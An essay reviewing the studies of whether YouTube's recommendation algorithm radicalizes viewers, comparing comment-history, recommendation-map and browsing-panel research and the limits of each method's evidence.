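# The YouTube radicalization studies and what they teach about predicting harms from AI

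## The claim that YouTube's algorithm radicalizes viewers

By 2018, people were watching about a billion hours of video a day on YouTube, Google's video-sharing site. Much of that viewing came through its recommender system, the software that picks which videos to show each user. From about that year, critics argued that this software was leading ordinary viewers step by step from mainstream videos to conspiracy theories and white nationalism. A sequence like this, in which recommendations lead viewers to more extreme videos than they were seeking, is usually called a rabbit hole. In the stronger version of the claim, the sequence ends in radicalization, a change in beliefs, feelings and behaviour that increasingly justifies violence between groups. Researchers have been testing parts of this account ever since, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "YouTube radicalizes people"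 combines several claims.

### How a video recommender works

YouTube says its recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside the video that is playing. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity. Later it began comparing each user's habits with those of similar users, so a tennis fan might get jazz videos because other people who watched the same tennis also watched jazz. This doesn't require anyone at the company to decide that tennis and jazz belong together, and the same kind of comparison can bring an extreme video to a new viewer without anyone labeling it extreme.

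*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a two-stage system. One model narrows millions of videos to a few hundred that a given user might watch next. Another model scores each of these candidates, and the site shows the user the highest-scoring ones. The score was expected watch time, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary that quotes the engineers at length. The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people opened and then abandoned.

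The model learns that score from past showings. Each time the site recommends a video, the user either clicks or doesn't. The training procedure counts a clicked showing in proportion to the time watched and an unclicked showing once, so for a given kind of video and user the model's output comes to roughly

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\text{total minutes watched}}{\text{showings without a click}}$$

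Since most showings get no click, this is close to the average minutes watched per showing. In a hypothetical example, two videos are each shown 1,000 times. If 20 people click on a lecture and watch for five minutes each, its score is 100 minutes divided by 980 unclicked showings, or about 0.10. If 60 people click on a video with a misleading title and leave after half a minute, its score is 30 minutes divided by 940, or about 0.03. Ranking by watch time instead of clicks therefore moves the lecture ahead of the misleading video. Neither ranking accounts for how a video affects the viewer.

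Watch time is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers or users want. The engineers wrote that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". YouTube's recommendations relied mainly on clicks until 2012, when the company added watch time and, by its own account, views immediately fell 20%. It has since added likes, shares and surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, along with a model that predicts how those who skipped the survey would have answered.

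Then the system retrains on what users did with its suggestions. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a version that learned from logs of clicks and watch time, which YouTube gathered every few hours. Such logs have a built-in gap: they contain reactions only to videos that earlier versions chose to recommend. The engineers corrected for it by weighting each logged example by the ratio

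$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the probability that the new version would recommend video *a* to a user in state *s*, and β is the probability that the older versions did. A video that the old system rarely showed and the new one favours counts for more. The training target also changed. In place of the watch time from one showing, this version aimed at the sum of rewards over a series of interactions, so a video could also earn credit for the viewing that came after it. In the live experiments on YouTube that credit reached only 4 to 10 hours ahead (whether a system with such a target learns to change its users' tastes is a separate argument).

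YouTube's recommendation system has changed since the critics wrote. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) reported in *PLUM* that YouTube now uses an adapted language model to pick candidate videos. The model represents each video as a short string of code words. It is trained on watch histories and logged clicks to generate the string for the video a user is likely to click next. The basic loop of predicting, showing, recording and retraining remains, but a study from 2019 or 2020 measured a different system from today's.

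The standard estimate is that recommendations drive 70% of watch time on YouTube. It comes from a statement by Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2018, which Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) reported. A figure of 75% also circulates, for instance in CBS News' *CES* (2018), but CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) corrected it to "more than 70 percent" within hours. Mohan's number covers all videos, including cooking and music, and doesn't measure how much of that viewing would have happened without recommendations. The homepage includes videos from channels a user already subscribes to, and a subscriber who clicks on one might well have looked for it anyway.

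### Where the claim came from

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendation algorithm in 2010. He told VICE News, in *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*, that the company was tuning it to keep people on the site as long as possible, and that this favoured conspiracy videos. He explained to KQED that a viewer who comes to think all other media are lying will spend all their time on YouTube. His account of the company's goal is insider testimony, but his claim about which videos that goal favoured is a theory. The theory is plausible, but it depends on viewing far beyond the current video, which the 2016 scoring formula captured only indirectly.

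Chaslot also collected data with a program that entered a query and extracted the videos YouTube recommended most often. He then compared these with search results for the same query. In one such test, 70% of the recommendations that followed a video on climate change called climate change a hoax, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017). On the eve of the 2016 American election, he found that more than 80% of recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the query was "Trump" or "Clinton" (quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"*, 2022). Search results were a sensible baseline, though later retellings tend to omit them. But the program lacked a real viewer's history and opinions, and its counts didn't measure how many people received these recommendations. YouTube could have supplied that number, but it published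 only views and likes for each video and withheld how often it had recommended the video, as MIT Technology Review (2018) pointed out.

Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina, gave the claim a lasting phrase in the title of *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018). In 2016, she watched Trump rallies on YouTube to check some quotations, and the site began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. Before long, YouTube was showing her left-leaning conspiracy videos, including some alleging that the American government was behind the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She inferred that the algorithm had found that people are drawn to content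 more extreme than what they started with.

*How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) called the exercise unscientific the next day, although its headline stated the exercise's conclusion as fact. Tufekci herself wrote that good data was hard to come by. She cited Chaslot and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which had found that YouTube recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Chaslot had helped with that investigation, so the two sources were not independent. (Google had fired him in 2013, citing his performance; he says the real reason was that he pushed too hard for changes.) She also cited Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia, who searched for "crisis actor" and followed the up-next suggestions to a network of some 9,000 conspiracy videos, but that search term is itself associated with conspiracy theories.

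The jogging example also has a more ordinary explanation. People who make videos about running are mostly keen runners, so a system that recommends more videos on the same subject will drift towards enthusiasts whether or not it favours intensity. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare the recommendations with the videos available on the subject and with what similar people choose without recommendations.

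The same year, Rebecca Lewis, then at the research institute Data & Society, described a different mechanism in *Alternative Influence*: viewers could find extreme commentators through guest appearances on shows they already watched. She traced about 65 political commentators across 81 channels and recorded by hand who had appeared as whose guest between January 2017 and April 2018. These appearances formed a dense web that ran from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists. Her main illustration is an interview in which the talk-show host Dave Rubin let Stefan Molyneux present claims about race and intelligence almost unchallenged, then linked to further material from Molyneux's team. A viewer who trusts Rubin meets Molyneux without a recommender, and Lewis concluded that the pathway would remain even if YouTube removed its recommendation algorithms. She quoted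 a commenter who planned to subscribe to Molyneux, but wrote that it would take more empirical research to know how far such appearances radicalize viewers. She later complained, in *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* (2020), that public attention had fixed on the algorithm alone.

The most detailed case is Caleb Cain's, which Kevin Roose profiled in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019). Cain was a liberal college dropout, broke and depressed, who spent several years absorbed in far-right YouTube before turning against it. He gave Roose his entire history on the site, more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. It shows that his viewing more than doubled in 2016 to nearly 4,000 videos, with most of his media diet coming from far-right channels. He said he never accepted Holocaust denial or the need for a white state. In 2018 YouTube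 began recommending left-wing creators who deliberately covered the same topics as the far right so that the site would suggest them to the same audience, and Cain watched their videos and moved left.

Cain's log of videos and searches is better evidence than his memory, but it begins in 2015, and YouTube recommended the Molyneux self-help video that first drew him in during late 2014. The log also leaves out the recommendations he ignored. His later move away from the far right is hard to explain if the algorithm only pushes people toward extremes. It seems more like a system that follows topics and audiences wherever creators take them. Roose found Cain because Cain had been radicalized and said so on YouTube. A case chosen that way shows that radicalization can happen, at least to a lonely young man watching persuasive broadcasters, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

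YouTube officials told Roose that internal tests showed that people who watched one extreme video then got more moderate recommendations on average. The officials declined to share the data.

### Five links

Spelled out, the full claim needs all of the following:

1. The objective favours extreme videos. A system that maximizes watch time, or something near it, scores them above milder videos on the same subject.
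2. The system recommends such videos to real users.
3. People who were not seeking them watch them.
4. Watching changes what those people believe.
5. The changed beliefs lead to harm, such as harassment or violence.

Each can be true without the others. YouTube could recommend extreme videos that almost everyone skips. People could watch many extreme videos but find them mostly through subscriptions and links from other sites. Viewers could also have formed their beliefs before watching.

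The early evidence shows what YouTube trained its system to predict, but not whether extreme videos scored well on that measure. YouTube denies that they do. It reports that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the earth is round. The watch-time result is real evidence, but it concerns tabloid material, not political extremism. The view counts don't address the question, because a recommender scores videos for one user at a time. A flat-earth video that bores 99 people in 100 will get few views on average but may still rank first for the hundredth person. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the scores the system gave to extreme and mild videos for the same users, and those scores are internal to YouTube.

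Chaslot's counts, Albright's network and Tufekci's accounts all concern what YouTube recommended. The evidence on what people then watched was Cain's log. The evidence on belief was Cain's own story and an analysis of messages in far-right chat rooms by the investigative site Bellingcat, which Roose cites. Members of those chat rooms named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. This is some evidence, but it leaves out everyone who watched the same videos and was not converted. The early accounts offer the least evidence on harm. The death threats in Roose's article were sent to Cain, after he had left the movement.

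Researchers had two obvious ways to do better. One was to record what the platform recommends to sock puppets, which are automated browsers or accounts that imitate users. This method doesn't show what real users watch. The other was to recruit a browsing panel, a group of real people who agree to let researchers record their web use. A panel shows what people watch, but not what they would have watched on a site with a different recommender.

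That missing comparison, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same user without the recommendations, or with different ones. Similarly, someone whose headache lifts within an hour of taking a pill can't tell from that alone whether the pill worked, since the headache might have gone away anyway. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that arguments about recommenders based on engagement (measured activity such as clicks, watch time and comments) often leave out the question "compared to what". Every site has to put its videos in some order, and search results or a list of the newest uploads can show people extreme material too.

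A null result means that a study detected no effect, but there may still be one that is too small or too rare for the study to detect. Even a rare effect could matter on YouTube, whose audience Roose put at two billion people a month. If recommendations radicalized one in 100,000 of them, that would be 20,000 people, and a panel of a few thousand viewers would most likely include none of them.

### What YouTube changed in 2019

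On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin to recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline" content, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as September 11. The announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on where the site's recommendations led (Kelleher 2019, *Up Next*). The company said the change would affect less than 1% of videos and would start with a very small set of videos in the United States. Human evaluators would rate videos, and machine learning systems would extend those ratings to the rest. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Tufekci, writing in Scientific American, welcomed some response but thought the deeper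 problem was a business model that rewards whatever people watch most.

Two figures for the effect followed, and both circulate in looser forms than the company gave them.

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the watch time this type of content got from recommendations in the United States had fallen by over 50%. The same post on Google's Indian blog, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), gives that percentage for "the number of views" instead. The two measures can change by different amounts. For example, if people stopped opening short clips but kept watching long ones, views could halve while watch time barely changed. Neither version gives dates for the comparison or the amounts behind the percentage.

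In December YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* raised the figure to a 70% average drop after more than 30 changes. According to its footnote, the figure covers watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation in the United States that came from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning suggestions of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It compares the average from September 17 to October 14, 2019 with the level when the company began acting in January. This figure is unrelated to Mohan's 70%, which was a share of all viewing on the site. YouTube added that such content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos.

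When YouTube cut back its recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, the viewing that came from those recommendations among people who did not subscribe to the channels fell by more than two thirds. Taken at face value, the drop shows that the recommender had been bringing these videos to non-subscribers. Little else follows from the figure. YouTube decided what counted as borderline and revised its classifiers during the same months. The comparison is between viewing before and after the change, with no group of users left on the old system, and the outside researchers who tracked recommendations around that time had no access to the company's watch-time data. The category also fits the political worry poorly, since it includes flat-earth films but might not include a polite interview with a white nationalist. The figure also leaves out every other route to a video. Someone whom recommendations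 had led to subscribe to a conspiracy channel in 2018 could watch it every day in 2019 without adding to the total.

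## Comment histories and maps of recommendations: Ribeiro against Ledwich and Zaitsev

YouTube keeps its users' viewing histories private, but comments are public, so outsiders can see which accounts commented on which videos and in which year. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues used comments to look for people like Caleb Cain on a large scale. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, with 72 million comments from almost six million accounts, and checked whether people who first commented on milder political channels later commented on white nationalist ones.

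Ribeiro and his colleagues sorted most of the channels into three groups. The Intellectual Dark Web (85 channels) is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. Alt-lite channels (112) entertain white nationalist ideas but deny supporting white supremacy. Alt-right channels (84) openly promote racist and antisemitic politics, including a whites-only state. The other 68 channels belong to mainstream media outlets and serve as a comparison. Two of the researchers labeled most of the channels after watching at least five minutes of each. They agreed about three quarters of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels.

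### Following the commenters

The researchers picked out everyone who, during a given period, had commented on one group of channels and on no Alt-right videos. Then they searched later years for comments by the same accounts on Alt-right videos. One or two such videos counted as light exposure, three to five as mild and six or more as severe. For people picked out in 2017, the paper's appendix gives these results for 2018, at any level of exposure:

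| Commented in 2017 only on | People | Still commenting in 2018 | Commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 | Share of those still commenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% |
| Alt-lite | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% |
| Mainstream media | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% |

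Among people still commenting in 2018, those from the Alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web were about three times as likely as media commenters to have commented on an Alt-right video. Most of the people who had done so had commented on only one or two. This comparison leaves out everyone who wrote no comments on any of the 349 channels that year, about half of the people in the top row. When they are included, about 6% of the Alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web commenters had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with 1% of the media commenters.

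Ribeiro and colleagues also traced the Alt-right's commenters back to the channels they had commented on earlier. Of the people with light exposure in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels, and 7.6% only on Intellectual Dark Web channels. Adding people who had commented on both brings the total to roughly 40%. Former media commenters never made up more than 6%. The 40% describes the same movement as the 12% in the table, though it sounds much more alarming. The Alt-right's audience was small, so a modest fraction of the much larger milder audience was enough to supply a large part of it.

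The researchers call this migration even if people kept commenting on the channels they started with. Someone who commented on 200 Alt-lite videos and one Alt-right video in 2018 counts as having migrated. People also moved the other way. Of those who had commented only on Alt-right channels in 2017 and were still commenting a year later, 45% commented on an Alt-lite video and 54% on a mainstream media video. More people went from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right (44,017) than the other way (13,435).

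Big channels attract comments from all kinds of people, so the high rates of movement out of the Alt-right don't show that its audience was becoming more moderate. Some of the movement toward the Alt-right would likewise be expected of people who comment on a lot of political videos. Commenters in all three political groups were more active than media commenters, which gave them more chances to comment on an Alt-right video, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

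In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) objected to relying on comments because people comment on videos they dislike and very few viewers comment at all. Peterson's most popular video, for example, had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments. Ribeiro's team had a good answer to the first objection. They read 900 randomly chosen comments from the three groups and found only five that criticized the video.

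Their answer to the second is weaker. They wrote that Alt-right videos drew nearly one comment for every five views in 2018, but the yearly totals in their own appendix (2.7 million comments and 106 million views) give about one for every 39. That is still the highest rate of the four groups, but too low for commenters to represent viewers in general.

Comments also don't show how anyone found a video. The researchers considered the migration strong evidence that people were becoming radicalized on YouTube, but wrote that their work "provides little insight on why these radicalization pipelines exist". Press coverage often left out that sentence. In a blog post, *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, Ribeiro (2019) complained that people kept presenting his team's paper as a study of "the algorithm", when its findings were much more about how users moved.

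### A random walk through the recommendations

The paper does have a part about the algorithm. Between May and July 2019, the researchers repeatedly recorded two kinds of recommendation: the related channels that YouTube listed on a channel's page, and the videos it listed beside a video. From each kind they built a map of how channels lead to one another. The link from channel A to channel B has the weight

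$$w_{AB} = \frac{\text{recommendations from A to B}}{\text{all recommendations from A}}$$

They then simulated a user who starts on a channel in one of the groups and follows five recommendations at random. Large channels were more likely to be starting points, and at each step the chance of going from A to B was $w_{AB}$. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each starting group and counted how often the user reached an Alt-right channel.

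With channel recommendations, about 4% of walks that began on the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right within five steps, as did 1.5% of those that began on the Intellectual Dark Web. No Intellectual Dark Web or media channel in the data recommended an Alt-right channel directly, so the walks that reached the Alt-right from the Intellectual Dark Web must have passed through the Alt-lite, which matches the order of the supposed pipeline. With video recommendations, only about 0.05% of walks from the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right.

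The researchers trusted the channel result more, because that simulation lets a walk end when a recommendation leads outside the channels they had collected. In the video map, more than three quarters of recommendations led outside, and the researchers didn't let the simulated user follow them. So even 0.05% is probably too high, unless the missing channels included many Alt-right ones. But viewers mostly use the video list. The path behind the 4% is real, but it runs through related channels, which Ribeiro conceded in his blog post don't play a big role on YouTube. He defended them as a clue to how the system works when it has little information about a user.

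Real viewers don't choose recommendations at random, as the simulated walk does. A viewer curious about white nationalism might click on the one white nationalist video in a list of twenty, while most people would ignore it every time. The walk therefore shows which videos a viewer could reach through recommendations, but its percentages don't measure how likely a real viewer is to reach them.

The dates also make it hard to explain the migration with the map. The commenters moved between 2006 and 2018, but the researchers recorded the recommendations in mid-2019, months after YouTube had begun to demote borderline videos. Ribeiro rightly concluded from this that his team had failed to find evidence that the algorithm built the Alt-right's audience, but had not ruled it out.

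### Counting recommendations by the million

Mark Ledwich, a software engineer in Australia, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, posted their paper on December 24, 2019. They studied 816 political channels, most of them with more than 10,000 subscribers. A program visited the channels' videos every day without logging in and recorded what YouTube recommended beside them. The authors and a volunteer labeled the channels by hand, and the authors combined the labels into 13 groups, such as Partisan Right, Socialist, Conspiracy and White Identitarian.

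Ribeiro's simulated user was as likely to follow a link from an obscure channel as from a famous one, once it had arrived there. Ledwich and Zaitsev wanted to estimate how many recommendations people actually saw, so they multiplied each link by the channel's audience:

$$\text{impressions}_{A \to B} = w_{AB} \times \text{views of A} \times 10$$

The formula multiplies by 10 because the authors counted the top ten recommendations for each video. If a hypothetical channel gets 100,000 views a day and 5% of its recommendations point to Fox News, Fox News gets 50,000 impressions a day from it. The authors then subtracted the impressions going in the opposite direction. If YouTube recommended every channel in exact proportion to its views, the flows between any two groups would cancel out. A group that sends out more impressions than it receives is therefore getting fewer recommendations than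 its popularity predicts. This makes the balance a reasonable measure of amplification, the extra exposure that an algorithm gives to some content relative to a stated baseline.

Recommendations favoured mainstream outlets and the big partisan channels, while the White Identitarian and Conspiracy groups did worst. Viewers of conspiracy channels got an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for Partisan Right channels, mostly Fox News, than viewers of Partisan Right channels got for conspiracy channels. Socialist and social justice channels were also disadvantaged, so the main divide seems to be between broadcasters and independent creators. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations tend to stay within a group or close to it, which they counted as partial support for the idea of a bubble. They rejected the claims that YouTube favours the right, exposes people to more extreme videos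 than they would otherwise see, or leads mainstream viewers to the far right. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" visits to extremist content.

That is more than the numbers can support. Even if recommendations lead away from conspiracy channels on balance, some can still lead toward them, and a small flow could matter to the people who receive it. The formula also multiplies the recommendations shown to a logged-out browser by everyone's views, as if all viewers had been shown the same list. The data come from late 2019, after YouTube cut recommendations of borderline videos, so conspiracy channels should have been doing badly by then, and the paper can't show that they did badly in 2016.

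The two studies disagree less about recommendations than their titles suggest. Alt-right videos hardly appear in Ribeiro's video map either. Around 3% of the video recommendations from each of his three political groups went to mainstream media channels, and Ribeiro noted that many of these pointed to popular channels such as Fox News and CNN. Well under 1% of the recommendations from media channels led to the political groups. Both teams found that in 2019 the recommendations beside a video rarely sent a viewer with no watch history to white nationalist content.

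The two teams drew the line around white nationalism in different places. Ribeiro's team put Stefan Molyneux in the Alt-lite, while Ledwich and Zaitsev used him as an example of a White Identitarian. Molyneux's channel had 193 million views, three times as many as the largest channel on Ribeiro's Alt-right list. In Ribeiro's data, a viewer who goes from Dave Rubin to Molyneux, the route Lewis described, counts as having moved only from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite. Moving Molyneux to the Alt-right list would change how many people appear to have reached the extreme.

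### The dispute over logged-out data

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had spent a year studying radicalization on YouTube with his students. He objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had analyzed no real users and had no model of how users behave. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote in a thread that Tubefilter quoted. YouTube's critics claimed that it learns from what a person watches and then recommends more extreme videos, but a browser without a history gives it nothing to learn from. Two people who open the same clip of a Trump rally may get quite different suggestions if one has spent a month watching cooking videos and the other a month watching videos about immigration. A logged-out browser wouldn't show either set of suggestions.

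Tubefilter overstated the objection when it said the algorithm is "literally incapable" of leading a logged-out user to more and more radical videos. Suggestions depend on the current video as well as on the viewer, and Ribeiro's walks, which also began without a history, sometimes reached the Alt-right. Chaslot's program had no real viewer's history either, yet it found plenty of conspiracy videos. Quartz reported that Tufekci, who had cited Chaslot's findings in her own article, now laughed at "anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in". Treating the two cases differently is partly defensible. Extreme recommendations to a browser with no history show that YouTube makes them to at least some visitors, but if that browser gets none, people with long histories might still get them.

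Ledwich and Zaitsev anticipated the objection. They wrote that they didn't expect a "drastic difference" for users with accounts, because YouTube's engineers had described the system and it would be odd for the company to apply very different criteria to the two kinds of user. But McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that the engineers' paper they cited describes recommendations based on a user's watch history, demographics, time and location. The same criteria can therefore produce different lists for users with different histories. McCann still thought the data valuable, and rewrote the abstract so that its conclusions applied only to people new to the site.

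Ledwich and Zaitsev replied to Narayanan's criticism in a Medium post. They argued that counting recommendations is useful in itself and could inform qualitative research on radicalization. They also cited "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists, who were complaining that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. This argument has some force, because those creators had lost traffic from real users with real histories. But total traffic can fall while a few viewers get more conspiracy videos than before. Ledwich had announced on Twitter that the algorithm "has a deradicalizing influence", but according to Tubefilter, Zaitsev told another outlet, FFWD, that the two hadn't really claimed this, only that it was a leap to say that the algorithm radicalizes people.

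Narayanan's objection also applies to Ribeiro's map. Ribeiro's team never logged in, and they visited channels in random order so that YouTube couldn't adapt to a browsing session. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* notes the missing personalization as a limitation of both studies. The two teams differ in how much they concluded from their maps. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that personalization "could reveal a completely different picture" and declined to make bold claims about the algorithm.

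The objection doesn't affect the comment histories, because real people with personal recommendations wrote those comments. But the histories don't show what YouTube recommended to those people, and the map doesn't show what anyone did with a recommendation. Joining the two halves of Ribeiro's paper into a single story, in which the algorithm caused the migration, takes an assumption that neither half tests. (Later researchers tackled the first gap by training automated accounts on chosen viewing histories.)

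Narayanan concluded that there is "no good way for external researchers to quantitatively study radicalization". He thought YouTube could do it, but only in a very limited way.

### A rival explanation: supply and demand

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, a paper that had circulated in draft since 2019, the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips (2022) proposed that the far right might have grown on YouTube without anyone changing their mind. They suggested that an audience for white nationalist video already existed but had nothing to watch, because television would not serve it. YouTube let one person with a webcam make an hour of video in an hour and live on viewers' donations. Some of the potential audience was lonely or out of work, with a lot of free time, and the channels offered company as well as politics. On this account, the recommender matters mainly because it helps such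 viewers and creators find each other. The draft mocked the alternative as a "zombie bite" theory, in which exposure to a video is enough to infect the viewer.

Munger and Phillips based their argument on trends for 35 right-wing channels, which they divided into Conservative, Alt-lite and Alt-right. Views of Alt-lite and Alt-right videos rose until mid-2017 and then fell steeply, even as those channels uploaded more. Conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. Munger and Phillips suggested that many viewers had watched the Alt-lite because it was the closest thing available to their own conservative views, and left when more conventional conservatives arrived. The decline began about a year and a half before YouTube announced its changes of January 2019, so those changes can't have caused it.

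These trends are less reliable than they look. In his blog post, Ribeiro pointed out that YouTube had banned the channels ranked first, third and fifth by views in his own Alt-right data. If the trends left out those channels' videos, that alone could produce a decline. His team's appendix covers more channels and shows a milder decline. Between 2017 and 2018, views fell by about a fifth for Alt-lite videos and by only 2% for Alt-right ones. Munger and Phillips collected their data again in May 2020 and reported that older Conservative videos had since gained so many views that the original trends were hard to see. Steven Crowder's channel alone had gained a billion views.

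The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. In Ribeiro's appendix, comments on Alt-right videos more than doubled between 2017 and 2018 while views stayed flat. Comments on mainstream media videos rose nearly fivefold, also with flat views. If those totals are right, viewers were commenting more often across all of these channels, and some of the apparent growth in migration may come from people who had already been watching Alt-right videos for years without commenting.

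Ribeiro accepted that the "zombie bite" story was too simple, but argued that supply and demand can't account for the migration. He saw no reason why so many white nationalists would pass through milder channels first if they had been waiting for suitable videos. He thought the Alt-right had drawn new people in.

Munger and Phillips could answer that some viewers moved because more Alt-right videos became available. The Alt-right channels in Ribeiro's data published 958 videos in 2015 and 5,843 in 2018. A man who already held white nationalist views in 2013 might have settled for Alt-lite channels, then moved when something closer to his views appeared. His comment history would look the same as that of a man whom the videos had converted.

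If new supply were the whole explanation, though, the movement should have grown with it. Of the people who commented only on the milder channels between 2013 and 2015, and were still commenting in 2016, 10.2% commented on an Alt-right video that year. The equivalent figure for 2018, from the table above, was 12.0%. Between 2016 and 2018, the Alt-right's annual output rose two and a half times. This counts somewhat against the supply explanation, but it isn't decisive, since people with a fixed taste for such videos may need only a few of them, and may take years to come across the first.

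In the published paper, the authors call their account a hypothesis that fits the trends. They allow that recommendations may have played a large role, or that unannounced changes to the algorithm before 2019 may have hurt the far right. The draft was sharper. In a passage that Munger later reproduced in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, they argued that journalists and academics liked to blame the algorithm because this implied an easy remedy, in which Google would change some code and make them gatekeepers again. The reviewers weren't convinced that the view was so widespread.

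The supply and demand framework also allows for YouTube to influence which videos get made. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) built the framework around audience measurement, through which creators see their audiences as likes and views. A creator who sees that harsher videos do better may make more of them, and a recommender that brings those videos more views would strengthen that incentive. This effect would change the supply of videos, so none of the three teams could have detected it by comparing recommendations with the videos that already existed.

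## Records of what real people watched: Hosseinmardi 2021 and Chen 2023

Most viewers never comment, so the comment histories missed most of YouTube's audience. A browsing panel includes these viewers too. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) uses a panel run by Nielsen, a ratings company that logs the pages a representative group of Americans open on their desktop computers. The logs run from January 2016 to December 2019 and include 309,813 people who visited YouTube at least once. They cover the three years before YouTube began to demote borderline videos, a period that the 2019 recommendation maps did not cover.

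The panel is broad but thin. Its members opened 21.4 million videos, or about 69 each over the four years.

### The size of the far-right audience

Hosseinmardi and her colleagues took political labels from Ribeiro's team and from Ledwich and Zaitsev, and merged them into six categories. The far-right category includes the Alt-right. A separate category, "anti-woke", consists mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and other channels that define themselves by opposing social justice movements. The 974 labeled channels together accounted for 3.3% of the panel's watch time.

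For each month, the researchers sorted everyone who had watched at least a minute of these channels into communities by the kind of channel they mainly watched. More than 70% of people did at least four fifths of this viewing within one category.

| | Far right | Anti-woke |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who watched in an average month (estimate) | 335,209 | 764,405 |
| Share of all YouTube watch time in 2016 | 0.17% | 0.31% |
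| Share of all YouTube watch time in 2019 | 0.30% | 1.02% |
| Number of people in the community | Fell slightly after late 2016 | Grew considerably |

News of every kind grew from 8% to 11% of viewing over the same years, so far-right watch time grew faster than news in general. The far-right community didn't gain members, but its members watched more. By the end of 2019, the anti-woke channels had more watch time than any other political category except the mainstream left.

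The team had first posted the paper in November 2020 under a more alarming title, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*. In that draft's abstract, they reported a small but growing echo chamber of far-right viewers. In the published abstract, they described the same viewers as "a small and stable percentage of news consumers". Both versions cover the same four years, and in neither did the team find evidence that recommendations were responsible.

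The clearest change between the draft and the published paper is in the categories. The draft's abstract didn't mention anti-woke channels, which account for most of the growth in the published paper. Whether the far right was growing on YouTube therefore depends partly on whether a talk show that mocks feminists counts as far right. It also depends on whether growth is measured by watch time or by number of viewers. Far-right watch time still nearly doubled in the published numbers, which would fit the draft's description of a growing echo chamber, but the number of viewers fits the final description of a stable audience.

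### Traffic between the anti-woke channels and the far right

Ribeiro's team had found many people moving from milder channels to the Alt-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for the same movement from month to month and concluded that their data didn't support the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. On average, 2% of the anti-woke community belonged to the far-right community a month later, while 6% of the far-right community moved the other way.

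A viewer had to do much more to count as having moved to the far right in Hosseinmardi 2021 than in Ribeiro's study. Someone who mostly watched Jordan Peterson and commented on one Alt-right video counted as a migrant in Ribeiro's study, but in Hosseinmardi 2021 would stay in the anti-woke community until far-right videos became the main part of their political viewing. Given that standard, 2% a month isn't obviously small. If every anti-woke viewer had the same 2% chance of moving each month, about a fifth would spend at least one month in the far-right community within a year. The true figure is probably lower, since the same few people may have moved back and forth.

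By the study's figures, roughly four times as many people moved to the anti-woke community from the mainstream left as from the far right. The left community was about 13 times as large as the far-right one, and 2% of it moved to the anti-woke community each month. The researchers say the far right supplies more of the anti-woke community's new members than any other group does, but it only supplies the largest share of its own members, not the largest number of people.

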